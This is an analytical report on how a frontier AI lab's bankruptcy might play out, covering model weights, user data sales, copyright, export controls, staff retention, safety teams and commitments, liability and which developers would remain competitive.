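A cloud company that stores the weights doesn't own them, and its contract determines what it can do with them. If the contract only lets it sell access to the model, a judge might see the arrangement as a service and refuse to apply section 365(n). The cloud company would then have a weaker claim than Microsoft's, because it would have to rely on *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), in which the Supreme Court decided that rejecting a contract doesn't cancel rights the other side already has.

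The automatic stay would bar a cloud company from taking the weights as payment for old bills, and probably from deleting them. Before a bankruptcy filing, though, only its contract would protect the lab, and cloud contracts often let the provider close an unpaid account and erase its contents.

### Selling user data: the 23andMe case

A lab's records of its users are valuable too, but a bankruptcy judge has less freedom to approve their sale. If the company's privacy policy forbids selling personal information, an independent ombudsman must first examine the proposed sale. The judge can then approve it only if nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

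23andMe had genetic data on about 13 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and more than 80% of them had joined its medical research. The drug company Regeneron made the highest bid in a May auction, $256 million, according to MedTech Dive. Regeneron later lost to a $305 million bid from TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up in May.

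Many customers asked 23andMe to delete their data before the winning bidder was known. By mid-June about 1.9 million, or 15%, had made that request, Fortune (2025) reports. Nearly 30 state attorneys general sued on 9 June because customers hadn't agreed to the sale. Two days later the ombudsman published a report in which he was unwilling to conclude that the sale complied with laws other than bankruptcy law, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Expects Sale to Former CEO Will Close in Coming Weeks* (2025).

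Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June, deciding that state privacy laws didn't require 23andMe to ask every customer for permission. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) quotes his view that the deal "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense". The data would stay where it was, under the same privacy policy and management, and customers could still delete it. California appealed and won a pause of a few days, but the sale closed in July.

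A company that bought all of OpenAI and kept running ChatGPT under the same privacy policy could make a similar argument. The argument would be much weaker for a rival that bought only the old conversations to train its own model. Users might also ask OpenAI to delete their data, as 23andMe's customers did. If 15% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users did so, OpenAI would have to handle 180 million requests, possibly with a much smaller staff. European users have further rights under EU privacy law, which an American bankruptcy judge can't waive.

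### What copyright claims would mean for a buyer

Labs have trained their models on vast amounts of text and images, often without the owners' permission. A bankruptcy sale would protect the buyer from most claims about the lab's past conduct but, as lawyers at Spencer Fane point out, not from claims about its own use of the model.

Suppose a group of publishers wins $5 billion in damages from a bankrupt lab for training a model on their books. Their claim is unsecured, so if unsecured creditors receive 25 cents on the dollar, the publishers get $1.25 billion from the estate. If they then sue the model's buyer for selling access to it and win another $5 billion, the buyer has to pay the full amount. A court could also order the buyer to stop using the model.

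The publishers might well lose the second case. They would have to show that using the model infringes their rights, which is a different question from whether the lab was allowed to copy their books for training. Early US rulings on training pointed in different directions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to train a competing research tool. That June a judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not.

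A buyer would normally ask the seller to cover any later copyright losses, but a promise from a bankrupt lab is worth little. The buyer could instead pay less, buy insurance, or ask the court to hold back part of the price until the main lawsuits are over. Creditors would dislike the last option because they would have to wait for that part of their money.

### Five possible outcomes

The table shows who would decide each outcome and who would have the weights afterwards. In every row except public release, Microsoft and the cloud companies might still have copies.

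| Outcome | Who would decide | Who would have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to one buyer | The lab's managers, with the judge's approval | The buyer |
| Sale to several buyers | The lab's managers, with the judge's approval | Every buyer |
| State custody | The government, usually with the lab's or the court's agreement | A government agency |
| Public release | The board before bankruptcy, the judge afterwards | Anyone |
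| Deletion or abandonment | The board before bankruptcy, the managers or a trustee and the judge afterwards | Ideally nobody |

The lab would most likely be sold to one buyer, because the weights are worth most together with its customers, software and staff. The main risk is that the highest bidder has poor security or plans to remove the model's safeguards. The lab's directors might prefer a safer bidder, but they would have to overcome creditors in court who wanted the highest price.

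Selling copies to several companies could sometimes raise more money than selling to one. If one bidder would pay $9 billion to be the only owner, and four would pay $3 billion each for a shared right to use the model, the creditors would receive $3 billion more from the four. But if each of the four expected competition with the others to lower its profits and offered only $2 billion, a single sale would be better. The weights would also be only as secure as the most careless buyer kept them, and a leak from any one buyer could destroy the trade secret for all four.

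The government could get the weights by bidding in the sale, or by asking for a copy in return for its help. If it seized them, it would probably have to pay, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. Storing a copy would be cheap, but an agency would need computers and engineers to use the model. It might also use the model in ways the lab had refused to allow. By March 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had already clashed over military use of Claude.

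A lab could release its weights to the public, but creditors would object as long as somebody was willing to buy the weights. Supporters could pay the creditors to allow the release. In 2002 users of the 3D graphics program Blender raised €100,000 to buy its code from the investors in the failed company behind it, then released it for anyone to use. A frontier model would cost far more, at least until it was out of date.

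Public release also can't be reversed, because nobody could withdraw the copies. People with enough computers could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Releasing a lab's best model could give criminals abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, but an older model that was weaker than the free ones already available would add little risk.

Deleting the weights would avoid that danger but leave creditors with nothing from them. A board that deleted them while the lab was insolvent could expect lawsuits, and after a bankruptcy filing it would need the judge's permission. Judges in copyright cases might also require the lab to keep the weights as evidence.

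Abandoning the weights could be much worse than deleting them. A bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that is worthless or costs too much to keep, and the property then normally returns to the bankrupt company. If that company had no staff left, its weights could sit on rented computers until somebody erased or stole them. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court barred trustees from abandoning hazardous waste in violation of laws that protect public health and safety. A state could try to apply that ruling to a dangerous model, but it would need a law that clearly covered the danger.

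### Could the weights leave the country?

A foreign buyer would need to pass a national-security review, but export controls could also restrict an American buyer. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco can count as exporting it to that engineer's home country.

The US government has shown how quickly it can use these rules. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it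 switched both models off for everybody.

On 26 June the department let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the restrictions on both models. If a similar order arrived during a bankruptcy, a lab that had already lost many of its engineers might have to bar some of the remaining ones from using its models.

The June order had a weak legal basis because the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, though it had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to cloud software generally wasn't an export. The case for controlling a transfer of weights is stronger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt never sees the underlying technology, whereas someone who receives the weights probably does.

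The department no longer has a special export category for weights. It created one in January 2025 but never enforced it, and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No standing rule therefore specifically covers the sale of a lab's weights to a foreign buyer, but the department could still send the lab a letter like the one Anthropic received.

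### Keeping the weights secure

Theft becomes more likely when a lab is running out of money. Engineers who leave may still have working passwords, and those who stay may have to do several jobs. If the lab stops paying a security contractor, there may be nobody watching for unusual downloads. Potential buyers also want to inspect the model, but the lab can let them test it without giving them the weights.

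A security lapse could weaken the lab's legal rights even if nobody stole anything. To claim the weights as a trade secret, the lab has to show it took reasonable steps to protect them. Baker Donelson's lawyers warn that companies that have cut security staff may struggle to show this. Someone accused of taking the weights could use those cuts as a defence. If the weights became public, the buyer could still sue the thief, but probably couldn't stop everyone else from using them.

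Protecting the weights would cost little compared with running the lab. Even if it cost $200 million a year, that would be 0.5% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027. A bankruptcy lender would have good reason to pay for it, because a leak could destroy much of the value of its collateral. The risk of a leak may be higher in the weeks before a filing, when managers are trying to save cash and no judge or lender is supervising them yet.

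### What customers would face

Customers would lose the service as soon as the lab could no longer pay for the computers that run it. In Chapter 11 they would probably have weeks or months to prepare, because the lab would want to keep its customers until it found a buyer. In Chapter 7 the service could stop almost at once, unless the judge let the trustee run the business for a while.

Anthropic's customers had no notice when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised businesses to check how deeply they had built such models into their tools and to plan for interruptions. Customers could still fall back on Anthropic's older models because it withdrew only the two newest. If a lab closed, all its models could become unavailable at once.

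A business that uses a model for ordinary writing or coding could often switch to a rival within days. One that has tested a model for medical or legal work would need longer, because it would have to repeat those tests. Customers who have paid a lab to fine-tune a model usually can't take the result with them, since it works only with the lab's weights. If they saved their training examples, they could use them to fine-tune another model.

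Some customers may try to protect themselves with escrow, in which the lab gives a copy of the weights to an independent company that releases it to the customer if the lab stops providing the service. The release is more likely to be enforceable if the contract ties it to the loss of service rather than to bankruptcy, because bankruptcy law often overrides terms that take effect only because a company has filed.

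Escrow works better for a small model than for a frontier one. Most customers couldn't afford the computers to run a frontier model, and a lab would be reluctant to let thousands of them claim the weights, its most valuable secret. It would be more practical for a cloud company that already runs the model to keep it available for, say, 90 days after the lab closes. The lab would have to agree to this in advance, and someone would have to pay for the electricity and chips.

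Customers who had paid in advance would become creditors. Individuals, but not businesses, have priority over ordinary unsecured creditors for up to $3,800 of such payments, which would cover most annual subscriptions.

### Would Anthropic's promise to keep its models survive?

Anthropic has promised not to delete the weights of any model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. It announced this on 4 November 2025, according to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Its reasons include the interests of users who value a particular model, future research, and the possible welfare of the models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic withdrew from general service in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under the policy.

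Anthropic says the promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". A company still exists during Chapter 11, so the promise would continue. But it wouldn't automatically bind a company that bought the weights, and it could end once Anthropic had sold its assets and dissolved. It is also a public statement, not a contract that someone could easily enforce.

A buyer could agree to keep the promise as a condition of the sale, much as TTAM made privacy commitments to 23andMe's customers. Storing a two-terabyte model would cost only about $480 a year, at 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Anthropic could also give copies to an independent archive before it got into trouble, along with enough money to look after them. The archive would then need to protect those copies from theft for as long as the models could still do harm, which would cost far more than storing them.

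## What would happen to the staff, the safety teams and the safety promises?

The researchers most in demand would probably leave a struggling lab months before it ran out of cash. Its safety teams would more likely lose computing power than close altogether. Most of the lab's safety promises wouldn't bind a company that bought its models, although state and EU laws would still cover many buyers.

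### How a lower valuation cuts pay

OpenAI's staff receive much of their pay in shares. The average was about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and the total equalled 46% of the company's revenue (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Adjusted for inflation, Google paid about a sixth as much before it went public.

Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and gets $1.5 million a year in shares. If the share price falls by three-quarters, the researcher's annual pay drops from $1.8 million to $675,000. Any shares the researcher still holds from earlier years lose three-quarters of their value too.

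The lab could make up the difference with more shares or with cash, but both are expensive. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $10.4 billion a year. That is 0.8% of the company each year at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but 3.5% at $300 billion, and the new shares would dilute existing shareholders, including staff. Paying the same amount in cash would raise OpenAI's forecast burn for 2027 from $40 billion to about $50 billion.

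Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion of shares. In August OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from its employees at a valuation of $852 billion (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). That $7 billion is nearly two months of OpenAI's cash burn at the 2026 rate, so a lab short of cash would probably stop buying back shares.

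Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Anthropic can therefore offer recruits shares with a known price, which OpenAI can't do until it lists.

The people with the best outside offers would leave first, and they are often the ones the lab most needs. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher can start at a rival the next day, as long as they don't take trade secrets with them. A large company could also license the lab's technology and hire a whole team at once. Each departure makes the next model less likely to succeed, which gives the remaining staff another reason to leave.

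How quickly staff would leave depends on who else is hiring. If investors refused only OpenAI, its rivals would have plenty of money for recruitment. If they abandoned every lab, Anthropic's shares would fall too, and Google and Meta could choose from many more applicants, so many people would stay because they had nowhere better to go. Foreign staff would have less time to search, since a worker on an H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor.

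### Retention bonuses in bankruptcy

A bankrupt lab could offer key people a bonus for staying until it found a buyer. Section 503(c) of the Bankruptcy Code makes it hard to pay insiders, mainly directors and senior officers, this kind of bonus. According to Cooley's *Section 503(c) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2007), the judge must find that the person has a genuine offer of at least equal pay elsewhere and that the business couldn't survive without them.

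An insider's bonus also generally can't exceed ten times the average bonus of the same kind that non-managers received that year. If non-managers got $200,000 each for staying, a chief scientist who was also an officer could get at most $2 million. By comparison, Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million.

Most researchers aren't insiders, so the rules on their bonuses are looser. The judge still has to approve the payments but mainly asks whether the circumstances justify the cost. Creditors may well support the bonuses, because a lab without its researchers would sell for less.

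Some companies get around the limits by paying executives bonuses just before filing for bankruptcy. *Enhanced Authority Could Strengthen Oversight of Executive Bonuses* (2021), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, examines this practice. A trustee can sue to recover some of these bonuses, but the executives may have left by then.

### What laid-off staff could claim

A company that files for bankruptcy pays staff who keep working as a normal running cost. It typically also asks the judge on the first day for permission to pay wages owed from before the filing, according to National Law Review. Few judges would refuse, since unpaid staff would leave.

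People who lost their jobs before the filing are in a worse position. According to the law firm Troutman, up to $17,150 of the wages, holiday pay and severance each of them earned in the previous 180 days ranks ahead of ordinary unsecured debts. Anything above that ranks with the suppliers' claims.

Courts disagree about when an employee earns severance. A Delaware bankruptcy judge, Kevin Carey, ruled that an employee earns all of it on the day of dismissal, ABI reports. The alternative is to treat it as earned over the employee's years of service. Suppose an employee is due $75,000 of severance after five years at a lab that pays unsecured creditors 25 cents on the dollar. Under Carey's approach, $17,150 would have priority and be paid in full, and the employee would get a quarter of the rest, for a total of about $31,600. If the court spread the severance over the five years, only $7,500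 would have priority, and the total would be about $24,400.

The federal WARN Act requires most employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or pay for the missing days. A failing lab might qualify for an exception that lets a company closing a site give shorter notice if it was still looking for money and reasonably believed that a warning would scare investors away.

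Staff would probably get nothing for their shares. Even a claim for shares that the company promised but never delivered may rank with shareholders' claims. A federal appeals court in New York ruled this way in 2017 against former employees of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008.

### What safety work costs

Safety researchers' wages are a small part of a frontier lab's budget. A lab that employed 200 of them at a cash cost of $600,000 each would spend $120 million a year, or 0.3% of what OpenAI expects to burn in 2027.

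Safety teams' computing can cost far more than their wages. The teams run a new model thousands of times to look for dangerous abilities, train smaller models to study how faults develop, and use some models to monitor others. If this work took 2% of OpenAI's research and development spending, estimated above at $48 billion a year, it would cost $960 million a year, eight times the wages.

A lab could therefore keep its whole safety team and still save a lot of money by moving some of the team's chips to paying customers. Outsiders might not notice this for months, as with cuts to other research computing, but a mass layoff of safety researchers would be obvious.

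### Did earlier cuts follow from a shortage of money?

Most of the well-known cuts to safety and ethics teams happened at companies that had plenty of money. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had employed about 30 people in 2020. The layoffs were part of 10,000 job cuts, but Microsoft was making about $70 billion a year in profit. The newsletter Platformer reported that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

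OpenAI's case was closer to a shortage, though mainly of chips. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this research, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share. OpenAI was losing money, but investors were still eager to fund it and put in $6.6 billion that October.

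Anthropic weakened its voluntary safety policy in February 2026 because of competition, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026). It raised $30 billion in the same month. Google, which has large profits, moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind laboratory to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concerns that the team would lose access and independence.

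Public resignations are also poor evidence of a cash shortage. Several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Around the same time, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Her objection was somewhat related to money, since ads were a way to pay for free users, but OpenAI was about to raise $122 billion.

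OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 are harder to classify. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company put safety and research under one vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shut its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had described the closure as streamlining before a stock market listing.

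OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It says research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that no single team now sees all the risks together, but that nobody appears to have lost a job. The change therefore can't have saved much money. OpenAI had plenty of cash at the time, but its need for funding may still have played a role if it made the change partly to look efficient to investors.

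In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and neither side mentioned costs.

Twitter offers better evidence of what a real cash shortage does, although its safety staff dealt with abuse and illegal content, not AI. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 with about $13 billion of borrowed money, and soon said it was losing more than $4 million a day. He dismissed about half the staff within days but only about 15% of the trust and safety department, according to its head at the time, Yoel Roth. After deeper cuts, the company told Australia's online safety regulator that it had reduced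 its trust and safety staff by 30% and its safety engineers by 80%. Musk also wanted less moderation, so the lack of money explains only part of these cuts.

These cases suggest that safety work can lose out when it competes with products for chips or delays a release, even at a rich company. A cash shortage would make both conflicts worse.

### Would a lab that stopped racing need less safety work?

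If a lab can't afford to train new models, its safety researchers would have fewer dangerous abilities to look for and fewer urgent releases to test, so they could spend more time on the models it already has. They might also get more computing power, because take-or-pay contracts could leave the lab with idle computers, especially if funding had stopped for the whole industry.

A lab that was running out of money would probably race harder before it gave up. Suppose it has six months of cash left and a new model that is almost ready. A successful release could bring back investors and customers. Two more months of testing would use a third of that cash, so managers would have a strong reason to shorten the tests.

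A lab that has stopped training new models needs a smaller safety team, but it still needs one for as long as it sells access to its old models. Users keep finding ways around those models' safeguards, and criminals may try harder if they know that fewer people are watching. The danger is probably greatest earlier, while the lab is still trying to save itself with one more release.

### Which safety promises would survive?

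A lab's promises, like its debts, stay in force after a merger, but a company that buys only the lab's assets can usually avoid taking on most of them. The table shows what would happen in bankruptcy, where an asset sale is more likely.

| Promise or duty | During Chapter 11 | After an asset sale |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety framework | The lab can rewrite it | The buyer can drop it |
| Access for outside evaluators | The lab can end it | Ends unless the buyer agrees to continue |
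| California and New York laws | Still apply | Apply if the buyer meets the legal definition |
| EU rules | Still apply | Apply if the buyer offers the model in the EU |

**Voluntary frameworks.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe the tests and safeguards each company plans to use as its models become more capable. Users generally can't enforce them in court because they aren't contracts with the public. They also don't commit the labs to slow down regardless of what rivals do. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will host outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

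**Evaluators' access.** In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

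A bankrupt lab could reject such an agreement like any other contract. The evaluator could claim damages, but it would have lost access rather than money, so the claim would be small. Ending access would save the lab little money. Managers might end it anyway because a critical report during an auction could lower the price, although a careful bidder would want to read that report before making an offer.

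Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. According to ABC News, Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Employees who fear for their jobs in a shrinking company may be even more cautious about talking to evaluators.

**State laws.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law makes a voluntary framework a legal duty, but a lab can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

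A bankruptcy filing doesn't suspend these laws. Federal law requires a trustee, or managers running a bankrupt company, to obey state law. The automatic stay doesn't stop a state from enforcing its safety rules, though the state can't simply collect an old fine.

California's duties might not apply to every buyer. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it reserves the strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Google and Meta would clearly qualify. An investment fund that bought the finished weights and hadn't trained anything might argue that it wasn't a frontier developer. Legislators could close this gap by treating whoever buys full rights to a model as its developer, as New York's legislature did in the bill it first passed in 2025.

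**EU rules.** Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A buyer that put its own name on the model and sold it in Europe would probably take on these duties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be about $1 billion for a company with OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

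Fines do much less to deter a lab that is about to fail, because its creditors would bear most of the cost. These laws therefore put more pressure on a rich buyer than on the lab in its last months, when it has the strongest reasons to cut corners.

### What directors owe to creditors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profits. They must also consider the people affected by their company's conduct, as Anthropic explains in its share prospectus.

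The directors still owe that duty after insolvency, and they don't start working only for creditors. In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), Delaware's Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent company can sue its directors on the company's behalf, but not directly for their own losses. Before insolvency, only shareholders can normally sue on the company's behalf.

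Creditors need this right because shareholders can gain from a risky release even when it is likely to lower the lab's value. For example, a lab might have assets worth $8 billion and debts of $10 billion, so its shareholders would get nothing if it closed today. Releasing a model early would give it a 20% chance of being worth $20 billion and an 80% chance of being worth $4 billion. The lab's average value would fall to $7.2 billion, but shareholders would gain a 20% chance of $10 billion. The creditors' average recovery would fall from $8 billion to $5.2 billion.

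Creditors could help to prevent a reckless release, but only because they want their money back. They would have little reason to pay for safety research that mainly protected the public. Directors could still approve such research because it serves the company's purpose or because an accident would reduce the company's sale price. But once a bankruptcy trustee takes over, the trustee's main job is to raise money for creditors.

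Outsiders can do little to enforce the public purpose. Delaware law generally lets only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares sue over whether directors balanced these interests properly. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. Shareholders who expect to lose everything may not bother to sue.

OpenAI made a more specific promise when it restructured in October 2025. Under its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. State officials could enforce this while OpenAI exists, but a company that bought only its assets would not be a party to those agreements.

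### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

Running out of money wouldn't trigger the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The board could still cite the charter to justify joining a rival instead of accepting a higher bid. It would first have to decide that the rival was close to building AGI and careful enough, and creditors who lost money would probably dispute that judgment. The charter also wouldn't exempt a merger from competition law. Since nobody outside OpenAI can easily enforce the charter, a board that wanted to keep competing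 could ignore it.

### Who would pay for a disaster?

A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as its money runs out. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose $200 million of safeguards would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. They would save $400 million in damages on average, so a company rich enough to pay the full damages should buy them. A lab with only $5 billion left to lose would save just $100 million on average, so it would be better off financially without the safeguards, and the victims would bear most of the risk.

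In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers whether AI developers could pay a sudden $20 billion bill, an amount he chose because it is roughly the most that insurers will cover for one company. Using finances from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but that many start-ups would go bankrupt. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, and OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, might have survived if investors had been willing to provide more money.

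Both labs are much richer now. Anthropic had roughly $249 billion after its listing, before fees, so $20 billion would take about 8% of its cash. For OpenAI, $20 billion would be 17% of the cash it is assumed to have at the end of 2026 ($117 billion), or six months of its forecast burn. OpenAI's operating loss was already $20.92 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026), and investors kept funding it.

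OpenAI would lose its ability to compensate victims as its cash ran out. If it burned $95 billion a year, its balance would fall below $20 billion about two and a half months before it reached zero. In practice, it would become unable to pay even earlier, because it would need the cash for suppliers and few investors would put in new money just to fund compensation.

In bankruptcy, most victims of a disaster would be unsecured creditors. In the earlier example of a $100 billion sale, unsecured creditors had claims of $200 billion and shared $50 billion. If victims added claims of $20 billion, they would receive only about $4.5 billion.

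The damage could also be far greater than $20 billion, and more than even a financially healthy lab could pay for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Trout thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter at least as much as companies' inability to pay for accidents. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover them. His argument is persuasive for a lab with plenty of cash, but less reassuring for a failing one, which would be racing to survive with few assets left to lose in a lawsuit.

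Trout's solution is to make the major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would lose money in a disaster, so it would have a reason to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Ordinary policies typically exclude such catastrophes. A compulsory policy could still pay victims after a lab went bankrupt, if the lab had kept up its premiums and the damage stayed within the policy's limit. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, although he says the company didn't fund the paper.

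## Which developers would remain at the frontier?

Google would almost certainly keep training frontier models in all three kinds of funding closure, and Meta probably would too, because advertising pays for their work. Anthropic has enough cash to go several years without new investors. OpenAI is the large developer most likely to drop out or change owner.

### Who pays, and who owns the computers

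Five American developers led the field at the end of 2025. The table gives estimates of their computing capacity from the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Main source of money | Main owners of the computers | Capacity used, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors and customers | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 million |
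| Google DeepMind | Google's profits | Google | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Customers and the stock market | Google, Amazon | 1.19 million |
| Meta | Advertising profits | Meta | 1.00 million |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX | 0.62 million |

The ranking is uncertain because DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI alone committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

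Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equal to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures imply a world total equal to about 20 million H100s, of which the five developers used roughly 30%. Epoch AI notes that their share is growing, but most AI chips still do other work.

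Renting computing power makes OpenAI and Anthropic depend on companies that also compete with them. Anthropic, for example, rents from SpaceX, xAI's parent. Zitron attributes Anthropic's profitable quarter in 2026 to discounts that Musk gave it in May and June.

Several younger companies also hope to reach the frontier. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever after he left OpenAI, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Both rely on private investors far more than Anthropic now does.

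### If investors refuse one lab

If OpenAI failed alone, its customers and researchers would mostly move to Anthropic, Google and other companies that could still pay for growth. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would look for new customers for the computers OpenAI had rented from them.

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve users. A rival that took over its users would need much of the half that serves them. The research half, about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would be free for training other models, and is more than xAI used for everything. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate to rent it, because Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has already agreed to buy.

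Google would gain users but lose OpenAI as a cloud customer. Zitron cites an estimate by the bank UBS that OpenAI will spend $12.5 billion on Google's cloud in 2027.

If Apple or Amazon bought OpenAI and kept training new models, there would still be five frontier developers. If Microsoft hired OpenAI's researchers, it could become a frontier developer. If nobody continued OpenAI's work, four would remain, and Google's share of the computing power used by the leading developers would rise from 26% to 36%, based on the 2025 figures.

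### If only private money stops

Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic can all sell shares on the stock market, so they would be mostly unharmed if private markets closed. OpenAI would have to go public, probably at a lower valuation. If it were valued at $625 billion, half its latest valuation, selling new shares amounting to 10% of the company would raise $62.5 billion, enough to cover about 19 months of cash burn at the rate forecast for 2027.

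Anthropic's first day of trading suggests a lab can find buyers even when investors disagree widely about its value. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. By mid-afternoon the shares had lost more than half that gain. Unlike OpenAI, though, Anthropic was close to breaking even when it listed.

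Younger labs would suffer most, since few have enough revenue to attract stock market investors. All five leading developers might survive, but a new lab would be much less likely to join them.

### If every market closes

Anthropic could probably survive a general closure of private funding for years if its customers stayed. Zitron puts its commitments over the three years from summer 2026 at more than $300 billion, or about $100 billion a year. If everything else cost an assumed $20 billion a year and revenue held at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would burn $52 billion a year, and its roughly $249 billion of cash would last almost five years. If revenue fell by half, the cash would last just under three years.

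OpenAI would run out of money sooner, between late 2027 and early 2029 on the earlier estimates. xAI's survival would depend on how much money SpaceX could spare from its rocket and satellite businesses and its June listing.

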